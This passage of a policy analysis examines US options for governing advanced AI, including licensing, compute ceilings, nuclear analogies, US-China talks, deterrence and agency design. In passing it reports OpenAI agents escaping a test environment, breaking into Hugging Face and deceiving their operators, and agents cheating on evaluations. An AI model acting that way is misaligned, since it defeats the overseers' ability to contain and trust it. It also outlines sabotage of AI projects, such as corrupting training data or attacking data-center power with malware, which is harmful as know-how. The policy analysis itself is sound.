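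An AI regulator could also assume the worst case and require a developer to show that a model would stay inside its test environment even if it tried to get out. Such a rule would have been relevant to OpenAI's tests in July 2026, because an outside team could have tried to break out of the test environment before the agents did.

A license could certify that an AI company had taken specific precautions, but it could not certify that the model was safe in the way a reactor license is supposed to. Engineers can pump air into a reactor's containment building to check for leaks, and the building won't behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a model might. Containment of a model also works only until the developer releases it to millions of customers.

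Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit compute instead of judging individual models. They cite proposals that set the first ceiling at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the bills before Congress. Some of their limits would be built into the chips. With "offline licensing", for instance, a chip would stop working after a certain amount of computation unless it received a new authorization code. A ceiling is easy to state and check, but it is better suited to stopping development than to licensing it, because it gives a regulator no way to decide which models above it are safe enough to allow.

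Sanders and Casar's bill would require companies to get authorization to develop advanced models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. If nobody can find a good way to judge a model's safety, the department would have to choose between writing weak rules and never lifting the bill's pause on advanced development.

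### Criminal penalties

In the release reprinted by Orlando Advocate, the sponsors of the superintelligence ban describe its 20-year maximum sentence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". They don't say which statute they mean. The table compares the ban with the main nuclear offenses in the U.S. Code.

| Offense | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Taking part in developing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |
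| Using an atomic weapon, or having one and threatening to use it | 30 years to life |
| Willfully building or running a reactor without a license | Up to 10 years, or up to life with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Willfully breaking a part of the act that has no penalty of its own | Up to 2 years, or up to 20 with the same intent |
| Breaking the proposed superintelligence ban | Up to 20 years |

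The sponsors' comparison is wrong, though it errs on the cautious side. The maximum sentence under the ban would be 20 years, five years less than the minimum for helping to develop an atomic weapon. Congress created that 25-year minimum in 2004. Before then, the maximum for a weapons offense without intent to harm the country was 10 years, half the maximum under the ban.

The state of mind prosecutors would have to prove matters more than the length of the prison term. The weapons statute punishes people who "knowingly" take part. Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers, and people acting outside a company, could go to prison for recklessly violating the ban. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to build a superintelligence.

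The lower standard, recklessness, suits the danger the sponsors have in mind. The law defines an atomic weapon by its purpose, and nobody builds one by accident, whereas a company could train a general model for office work and find that it met the bill's definition of superintelligence. A ban on only deliberate violations would miss that case. But a recklessness standard is fair only if people can tell roughly what is banned, and they can't tell from the bill's definition. Congress could fix this by attaching the prison terms to clearer acts, such as training a model above a compute limit without authorization. The closest nuclear offense would then be running an unlicensed reactor, which carries a maximum of 10 years in prison.

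Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide reports that they could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. That would probably deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars more than a fine would.

The bill was still in committee in November. If it doesn't pass by January 3, it will expire with the current Congress. The sponsors will then have to reintroduce it, and could correct the nuclear comparison when they do.

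### The Baruch Plan

National laws can't stop foreign laboratories, so Sanders and Casar also want international agreements against superintelligence. The United States first sought an international agreement to control nuclear technology in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mines to plants that could make bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

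The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should go first. The United States would give up its bombs only after inspections were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted to ban the weapons first and set up controls later. Moscow saw Baruch as asking it to open its territory and stop its own program while the Americans kept their monopoly, and Washington thought the Soviet proposal meant disarming in return for only a promise. The plan never got past the Security Council.

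Hendrycks and colleagues see a similarity between the Baruch Plan and proposals for a "CERN for AI", an international consortium, named after the European physics laboratory, that would lead the development of advanced AI. They note that policymakers have shown less interest in this than in a national project.

A US-China agreement could fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan. If both countries froze development on the same day, the American lead would become permanent, so China might insist on catching up first. If the United States shared its technology to win China over, it would give up its lead before knowing whether China would keep its side of the deal. China is in a better position than the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bomb in 1946. It already has capable models of its own, so a freeze would leave it a few months behind.

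### Inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors check the declarations. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Most states have since accepted it. Inspectors can't punish violations, but the agency's board can refer them to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

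This system is a poor model for an AI treaty between the United States and China because the five recognized nuclear powers don't have to accept it. Agreements between the superpowers are a closer match. For example, a 1987 missile treaty let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of one factory in the other's country. The Chemical Weapons Convention is also useful because its inspectors visit private plants that make ordinary products, as inspectors under an AI treaty would have to do.

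Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how inspections of large computing sites could work. Governments would keep a global register of advanced chips and track them from the factory to the buyer. Sellers would have to identify their customers. Inspectors would audit the supply chain and review records of how much computing each site had done. Governments could fine violators or seize unregistered chips. One of the paper's contributors works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development. Al Ramiah and colleagues assume that governments want to stop very large training runs, but they acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and that the political will may not exist.

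Inspectors have to find out what chips were used for, which is harder than counting them. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of it. If the record were true, they would arrive at the same snapshots.

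The inspectors would need access to the model and its training data, which a developer wants to hide from a rival state. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system as the inspector, which would examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied. They call this "speculative but increasingly plausible". Both countries would first have to agree on a system that neither had secretly altered. That may be harder than agreeing on human inspectors, after an incident in which OpenAI's agents deceived their own operators.

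A lower ceiling on training compute leaves a wider margin of safety but brings many more ordinary data centers under inspection. With a ceiling of 10^26 operations, inspectors could look for sites with about 32,000 chips, enough to reach the ceiling in a 90-day run. With a ceiling of 10^25, they would have to detect sites with about 3,200 chips, which need only 4.5 megawatts. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to detect, because a model learning this way spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions.

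Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last. Militaries want some of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and without verification each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Their doubt has some historical support. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program.

Governments have had more success when they restricted only activities they could check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. A first AI treaty could cover only the largest training runs. It would miss smaller and better hidden runs,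 but two governments that distrust each other might sign it.

### Talks between the United States and China

In arguing for talks with China in June 2025, Mark Beall compared the present with the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war. He concluded in his written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived".

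Beall also wanted the United States to dominate the commercial race through "deregulation and acceleration". It is hard to do this while avoiding a race to superintelligence, because the same companies, chips and researchers are involved in both races, and a better commercial model is usually also a step toward superintelligence. His position is consistent only if governments can agree on a point where commercial development has to stop.

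In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, Washington and Beijing took the small step of agreeing to a new dialogue on AI, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026). Both governments' accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say that officials will discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls it the "AI Dialogue". The White House's name doesn't mean that China has accepted talks limited to superintelligence in Beall's sense.

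Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

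An unwritten promise is weak, especially when it covers what happens inside military command centers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research group, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He supported the agreement but warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human might still make the final decision but have no time to disagree with the machine.

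The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline was inexpensive and useful, though it didn't limit any weapons, and the test ban followed within months. For a channel for AI to work, governments must learn of an incident in time. No official could have warned anyone about the Hugging Face attack during the eight days before OpenAI noticed it. A law requiring companies to report incidents quickly would make the channel more useful.

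The two countries have a way to talk about AI, but so far neither government has agreed to limit training or accept inspections. Around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

### Deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence rather than trust between the two governments. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, which gave both a strong reason not to attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is producing a similar standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

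They start from the claim that no major power can tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone. If the rival succeeds, it could dominate everyone else. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Other states will therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expects this will not try. The argument needs three more premises:

1. States can see a rival's bid for dominance in time.
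2. They can stop it.
3. Both sides know which projects would provoke an attack.

The case for the first premise is that frontier AI needs huge data centers, which satellites can find, and that states can also spy on the companies. Hendrycks and colleagues say that for most AI companies, a single flaw in Slack or the iPhone, unknown to its maker, would be enough for a spy to see what the staff are doing. They argue against a Manhattan Project for AI because China would easily spot a desert compound full of chips.

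The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that progress toward superintelligence is harder to observe than this suggests. Satellites can photograph a building but not a better training method, and the decisive step might be a software change at a data center that rivals have watched for years. Spies might learn of it, but they might also report a breakthrough that hadn't happened, and in a system that relies on sabotage, that false alarm could cause an attack.

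Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions a state could take to stop an AI project. It could start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It could then openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply with malware. Missiles come near the top of the ladder, though the strategy's supporters think they would probably be unnecessary. Defenders could build a data center underground, but this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

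Their model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges around 2010. It shows that sabotage can work, though perhaps not for long, since Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, doubted in 2025 that states could sabotage AI projects quickly and reliably enough for deterrence.

AI developers can also recover from some attacks more easily than Iran could. They save copies of a model throughout training, so a company that notices an attack within a day can return to the last good copy and lose about a day's work. Undetected sabotage would destroy much more work, perhaps a whole run. Destroying the chips would be worse still, but replacing 32,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost a little under $1 billion, which a large company or a government could afford if it could get the chips.

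Attacks high on the escalation ladder could start a war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear program as evidence that fear can drive states to preventive attacks. But the United States didn't carry out those plans, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States hadn't attacked the Soviet program either, and in both cases it accepted a nuclear-armed rival rather than risk war.

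Superintelligence might frighten leaders more than the bomb did, because it could give one country lasting control over the rest. The threat of sabotage is credible only if leaders believe this could happen. Trump calls the catastrophic risk a hoax, and his administration has approved large sales of AI chips to Chinese buyers. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that he would attack data centers to stop China from using those chips.

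The weakest premise is that there is a clear line. Nuclear deterrence has one, since everyone would know if a nuclear weapon had destroyed a city. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the line depends on what a foreign government believes, which may change without notice. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining the thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution.

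One possible line is the point where AI systems start doing AI research without people. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the race, argued in 2025 for an earlier line, because rivals would have little time to react once AI reached that point. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude led about a quarter of the work on its next models, under human supervision. If the danger comes from a gradual change like this, rivals may not be able to identify a single day when the company crossed the line.

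MAIM may also encourage countries to attack early, whereas mutual assured destruction encourages them to wait, because attacking first brings their own ruin. A country threatened by a rival's AI project has to act before the project is finished, and its best chance may be an early attack, even if the project would have turned out to be harmless.

To reduce that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries explain in advance what actions they might take, build large data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The last idea comes from a 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable. Countries would also let rivals inspect their data centers so that nobody sabotaged one that only ran chatbots.

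Inspections are hard to combine with sabotage, however. Inspectors could use a list of data centers, with the number of chips in each, to decide where to go, but saboteurs could use the same list to choose targets. A government that feared an attack would have good reason to leave its most important site off the list.

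## Which government bodies would be responsible for AI risk

Any system of testing, licensing or inspection for AI needs an agency to run it. No US agency has that job today. A few agencies test frontier models when developers agree, others study AI or coordinate policy, and some can give AI companies orders on narrower matters such as exports.

### Testing by agreement

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the government's main civilian body for testing AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten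 national security. It focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons.

CAISI also looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. It has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission because the company had published the weights, but it does need the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model.

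Officials have renamed the center twice without a vote in Congress. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The current name follows a September 29, 2026 order in which Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's website.

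Renaming the center is easy because it has no statute of its own. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, have been trying to give it one since 2024. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reports that they hoped to attach their bill to that year's defense bill, but Ted Cruz and a few other Republicans objected. They have since revived it. The bill would protect the center's existence but give it no power over companies, because the standards it develops would be voluntary.

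The National Security Agency (NSA) also assesses AI models. It is part of the Pentagon, spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to help defend AI systems against attack. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump issued on June 2, gave the agency's director a larger role. The order set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

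Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, call the order a notable shift for an administration that had favored a nearly hands-off approach. They say it gives the NSA and the Treasury central oversight roles. The Treasury would mainly help design the review and set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate repairs to software flaws. But the order explicitly states that nothing in its section on the review authorizes a compulsory license or preclearance. If the NSA director designates a model and the developer refuses access, the order gives the agency no power to require it.

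The NSA's test also covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at redesigning biological viruses would not be a covered frontier model. CAISSI could still test it if the developer consented.

The Energy Department has the most relevant expertise on nuclear weapons. Its 17 national laboratories had more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill. Some of them design and maintain nuclear weapons, so they can recognize when an AI model gives a dangerous answer about bomb design. Most AI companies can't hire their own staff to do this because the details are restricted data. Since 2024, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks by agreement with the company.

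These agencies divide the work mainly by type of weapon, and none has loss of control as its main responsibility. CAISI comes closest, and has published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which is directly relevant to how OpenAI's agents behaved in July.

### Bodies that study and coordinate

The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee must report on AGI to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Its tasks include working out how commanders can keep oversight of AI systems and how people can override them. AGORA's database of AI laws includes the committee's full instructions in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures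 Steering Committee")* (2025).

The committee can recommend how the armed forces should use AI, but it has no authority over how a company trains or tests a model. Its mandate ends on December 31, 2027. If Congress wants the Pentagon to keep planning for AGI after that, it will have to extend the mandate or create something else.

In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a more ambitious Pentagon body in an amendment to the next defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) describes an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Its staff would run war games about AGI crises and write response plans. They would also develop a way to limit the proliferation of AGI, possibly drawing on the Energy Department's rules for restricted nuclear data.

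Harrigan also wanted the office to assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI in a "centralized, highly secure" project. The same officials would then consider both nonproliferation and something like a Manhattan Project, although the two can conflict. The office would only study and plan, but its advantage over the steering committee is that it would have its own specialists. At least half of its technical staff would have graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field.

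The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, will lead it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other members: Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

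The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027, a day after the Pentagon's. Congress could receive two official reports on advanced AI within a week, one from military leaders and one from a group that answers to the White House.

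Clayton's appointment suggests Trump sees AI at least partly as a security matter. But Clayton is a corporate lawyer who used to lead the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he had been intelligence director for only two months, so Trump may have chosen him for other reasons. Clayton's view of the risk is close to Trump's. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

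Clayton can ask the intelligence agencies what China is doing, but his office gives him no power to regulate American AI companies. Of the four members named, only Ferguson runs an agency that regularly sues companies, usually for deceiving customers or competing unfairly. None of the four comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, the existing departments that the main AI safety bills would put in charge.

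### Where officials can already give orders

The Commerce Department's export control office has the strongest binding power over AI companies. But that power covers only exports, so the office can't order a test of a model that an American company trains and uses in the United States.

Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can also issue binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies. The June order instructed CISA to use them to improve those agencies' defenses. CISA could require the Agriculture Department to repair its software, but not OpenAI to improve the test environment that its agents escaped.

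The June order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This threat works better against criminals than against careless developers. The main federal hacking law applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, so prosecutors would probably struggle to convict anyone at the company under it.

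The White House has sometimes gone beyond the voluntary review. In July, Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described recent White House "clampdowns" on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. The abruptness of the restrictions worried foreign governments that rely on American models, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

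The June order could not have been the legal basis for a mandatory restriction. But a company that wants federal contracts and export licenses may find it hard to refuse a White House request, especially after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Such informal pressure can quickly delay a model's release, but it gives the public little chance to learn what standard the model failed to meet. A company could also find the pressure hard to challenge in court if officials never issued a formal order.

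### The agencies that bills would empower

Most of the main bills would replace part of this voluntary system with legal duties. They differ on which agency would enforce those duties and whether it would act before a release, after an accident, or both.

#### Commerce

In December 2024 the four senators behind that year's framework on extreme risks, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. According to Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The office would have written a "take-home test" for developers to run on their own models. The under secretary would then have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards against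 CBRN and cyber threats.

The bill presumed approval, so the government would have needed a reason to stop a release, and the developer would not have had to prove that the model was safe. It would also have required large data centers to report their owners and locations, and cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The FRONTIER Act would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI, but it would not require developers to get government approval before each release. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. The White House was already skeptical of strict requirements when Trahan and Obernolte released their first draft in June, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

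Commerce is a practical choice because it already has CAISI's testers and the export control office. But it has a conflict of interest, because it also promotes American business, and CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened its attention to safety.

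Critics of Commerce have a more recent example in the Megaspeed case. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months over suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. This doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced the decision, but a safety office at Commerce would face similar suspicions whenever it cleared a powerful company's model.

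#### Energy

A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make the Energy Department responsible for compulsory AI testing. The department would run classified tests, estimate the likelihood of dangerous incidents and prepare containment plans. Each year, it would also send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. Developers that failed to submit required information would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to MeriTalk.

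FedScoop reports that the Department of Energy could ask for a model's code, training data and weights. With the weights, government testers could run the model on their own computers instead of relying on the company's account of it. But each extra copy is another that spies could steal. The department is better prepared than most to protect a copy, because its laboratories have guarded nuclear secrets for decades, though not always successfully.

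Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, want to give the Department of Energy a narrower job. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a program in which the national laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks, such as revealing sensitive information, bypassing safeguards or behaving deceptively, and look for ways to reduce those risks. The bill would apply to major developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, according to Deseret News (2026).

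The ATOMIC Act fits the Department of Energy's expertise very well. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is a less clear fit because it also covers civil liberties and jobs. A physicist at Los Alamos may know how to test a model's answers about plutonium but has no special knowledge of how AI affects wages. The department also promotes AI by funding research teams to use it through its Genesis program.

#### Homeland Security

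Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. Politico's list of possible triggers includes an AI system that hides its capabilities or evades a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill generally covers companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

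A company that violated the act could owe up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. The harm that triggers a shutdown is also much smaller than the harm the FRONTIER Act uses to define catastrophic risk.

The Department of Homeland Security is used to handling emergencies, and through CISA it works with the hospitals, banks and power companies that a rogue system might attack. It knows less about frontier models than CAISI or the NSA, and its staff may also be overstretched. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to examine how recent staffing and budget cuts have weakened CISA's ability to detect and respond to AI-enabled attacks (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

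If a developer reported that its agents had escaped onto the internet, the secretary would have to decide within hours whether to shut down a model that hospitals and banks also use. Most of the technical knowledge would be inside the company that made the mistake. A shutdown power therefore works much better if government testers already know the model, and neither an emergency power nor an incident report ensures that they do.

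#### A new department or agency

Sanders and Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with the power to approve advanced systems. Roll Call reports that a board would give the department scientific and technical advice. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan prefers an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Khanna has also called for an AI agency. A new body could concentrate on safety without having to promote exports or run laboratories. But it would need time to hire staff and write rules, and it would compete with AI companies for specialists. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced development while their department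 did this work, so a slow start would matter much more to companies under their bill than under El-Sayed's idea.

#### Duties and discretion

Whichever department Congress chooses, the president will usually appoint its leader and can dismiss one who disagrees. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act and the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act can be used only if a secretary decides that a danger exists. Under a president who calls the danger a hoax, a secretary might never decide that.

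Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a developer would have to enter the testing program whether or not the energy secretary was worried about its model. A reluctant secretary could still run easy tests or ignore the results. But a company that released its model without taking part would be breaking the law, so the testing requirement would be harder to set aside quietly.

### Whether the danger or the comparison predicts the agency

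Lawmakers who see AI as similar to a weapon would presumably want the Pentagon to control it, while those who see it as similar to a reactor would want a licensing agency to do so. The table shows which danger and which analogy the sponsors of each main proposal emphasize.

| Proposal | Main danger | Main comparison | Body | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Misuse for weapons or hacking | Security review of foreign investments | Commerce | Review before release |
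| FRONTIER Act | Misuse and loss of control | None prominent | Commerce | Audits, reports and emergency suspension |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control, among several | The atom bomb, as one possibility (Hawley in 2023) | Energy | Compulsory testing |
| ATOMIC Act | Misuse for nuclear weapons | None needed | Energy | Testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control | An emergency off switch | Homeland Security | Shutdown |
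| Sanders-Casar bill | Loss of control | Nuclear weapons | New department | Approval and a ban |
| Moolenaar's 2025 letter | A rival state and spread to enemies | The Khan network | Commerce | Export limits |
| US-China commission's AGI program | A rival state | The Manhattan Project | Government program, with Pentagon priority for supplies | Funding and contracts |
| Harrigan's amendment | A rival state and theft | Nuclear secrecy | Pentagon | Study and planning |

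Lawmakers worried about the same AI danger have chosen different agencies to handle it. Those worried about loss of control have chosen Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and a new department. Those worried about weapons have chosen Commerce or Energy, and those worried about China have chosen Commerce as well as the Pentagon.

The nuclear comparison is little better as a guide to which agency a proposal would choose. Sanders compares AI with nuclear weapons more strongly than anyone else in the table, but he would bypass both the Pentagon, which would use such weapons, and the Energy Department, which makes them. Moolenaar uses a nuclear smuggler as his example and directs his proposals to the Commerce Department, because export law already gives it the power.

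There are two partial exceptions. A very specific danger can determine which body is responsible, as nuclear weapons do in the ATOMIC Act and hacking does in the June order. Proposals to build AGI for the government or plan for it as a military matter also tend to involve the Pentagon, but the nuclear comparison may not be the reason. Someone who already wants a large government project will naturally both cite the Manhattan Project and look for a department with a large budget.

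These nine proposals show that sponsors with the same fear can choose different agencies to address it. There are too few proposals to measure how often this happens, and several sponsors gave more than one reason for acting.

#### The 2024 framework

The senators' 2024 framework on extreme risks is the clearest counterexample, because its sponsors saw AI in security terms from the beginning but did not propose putting the Pentagon in charge. One sponsor, Jack Reed, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee at the time, and another, Angus King, sat on it.

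The Pentagon wasn't among the four options that the senators listed, according to the text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024):

- An interagency body could follow the model of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments review foreign purchases of American companies.
- Commerce could use NIST and its export control office.
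- Energy could draw on its supercomputers, its laboratories and its experience with classified and restricted data.
- A new agency could take on risks that don't fit any existing one.

Whichever body was chosen, developers would have had to notify it before training a frontier model and obtain a license before release, and it could have limited riskier models to vetted customers. The senators had identified the threats and the powers they wanted, but they still had four reasonable options for which body should hold those powers.

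By December they had chosen Commerce. Their announcement did not explain why, but a likely reason is that Commerce already housed the AI Safety Institute and was collecting reports from developers under Biden's order. They kept the CFIUS option as a model for the review procedure, but changed the license to a 90-day review with a presumption of approval. This was a much larger change for developers than the choice of department.

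The security framing limited what the regulator could consider. The license evaluation would cover only safeguards against weapons and hacking, so none of the four bodies could have refused a license over the risk that the developer would lose control of its model.

### Which committees oversee the agencies

The choice of agency also affects which members of Congress oversee the work. The House and Senate divide responsibilities differently, so a program's overseers in the two chambers can have different interests.

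| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Chip exports | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Energy's civilian research laboratories | Science, Space, and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
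| NSA | Armed Services and Intelligence | Armed Services and Intelligence |
| Consumer protection | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |

The Senate generally sends a bill to the committee responsible for its predominant subject, which may not be the committee that oversees the department the bill would empower. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would create a program in the Energy Department, but U.S. Congress records show that it went to the Commerce Committee. That committee's chair, Cruz, is much less enthusiastic about regulation than the two senators, who were still asking congressional leaders for a vote a year after introducing the bill.

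That referral may help the bill in January, when Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair, according to WilmerHale. She opposes a comprehensive federal law that would override state AI laws. Hawley and Blumenthal would then get a more sympathetic chair without changing their choice of department. If they wanted the Armed Services Committee instead, they could offer their proposal as an amendment to the defense bill, as Harrigan did with his.

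In the House, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, is set to lead the Science Committee. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* reports that her legislative priorities are quantum technology, fusion and AI, though she thinks politics may make AI harder than the other two. Her committee would be a natural place for a bill establishing CAISSI in law. A bill to regulate companies more broadly could also involve the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the senior Democrat.

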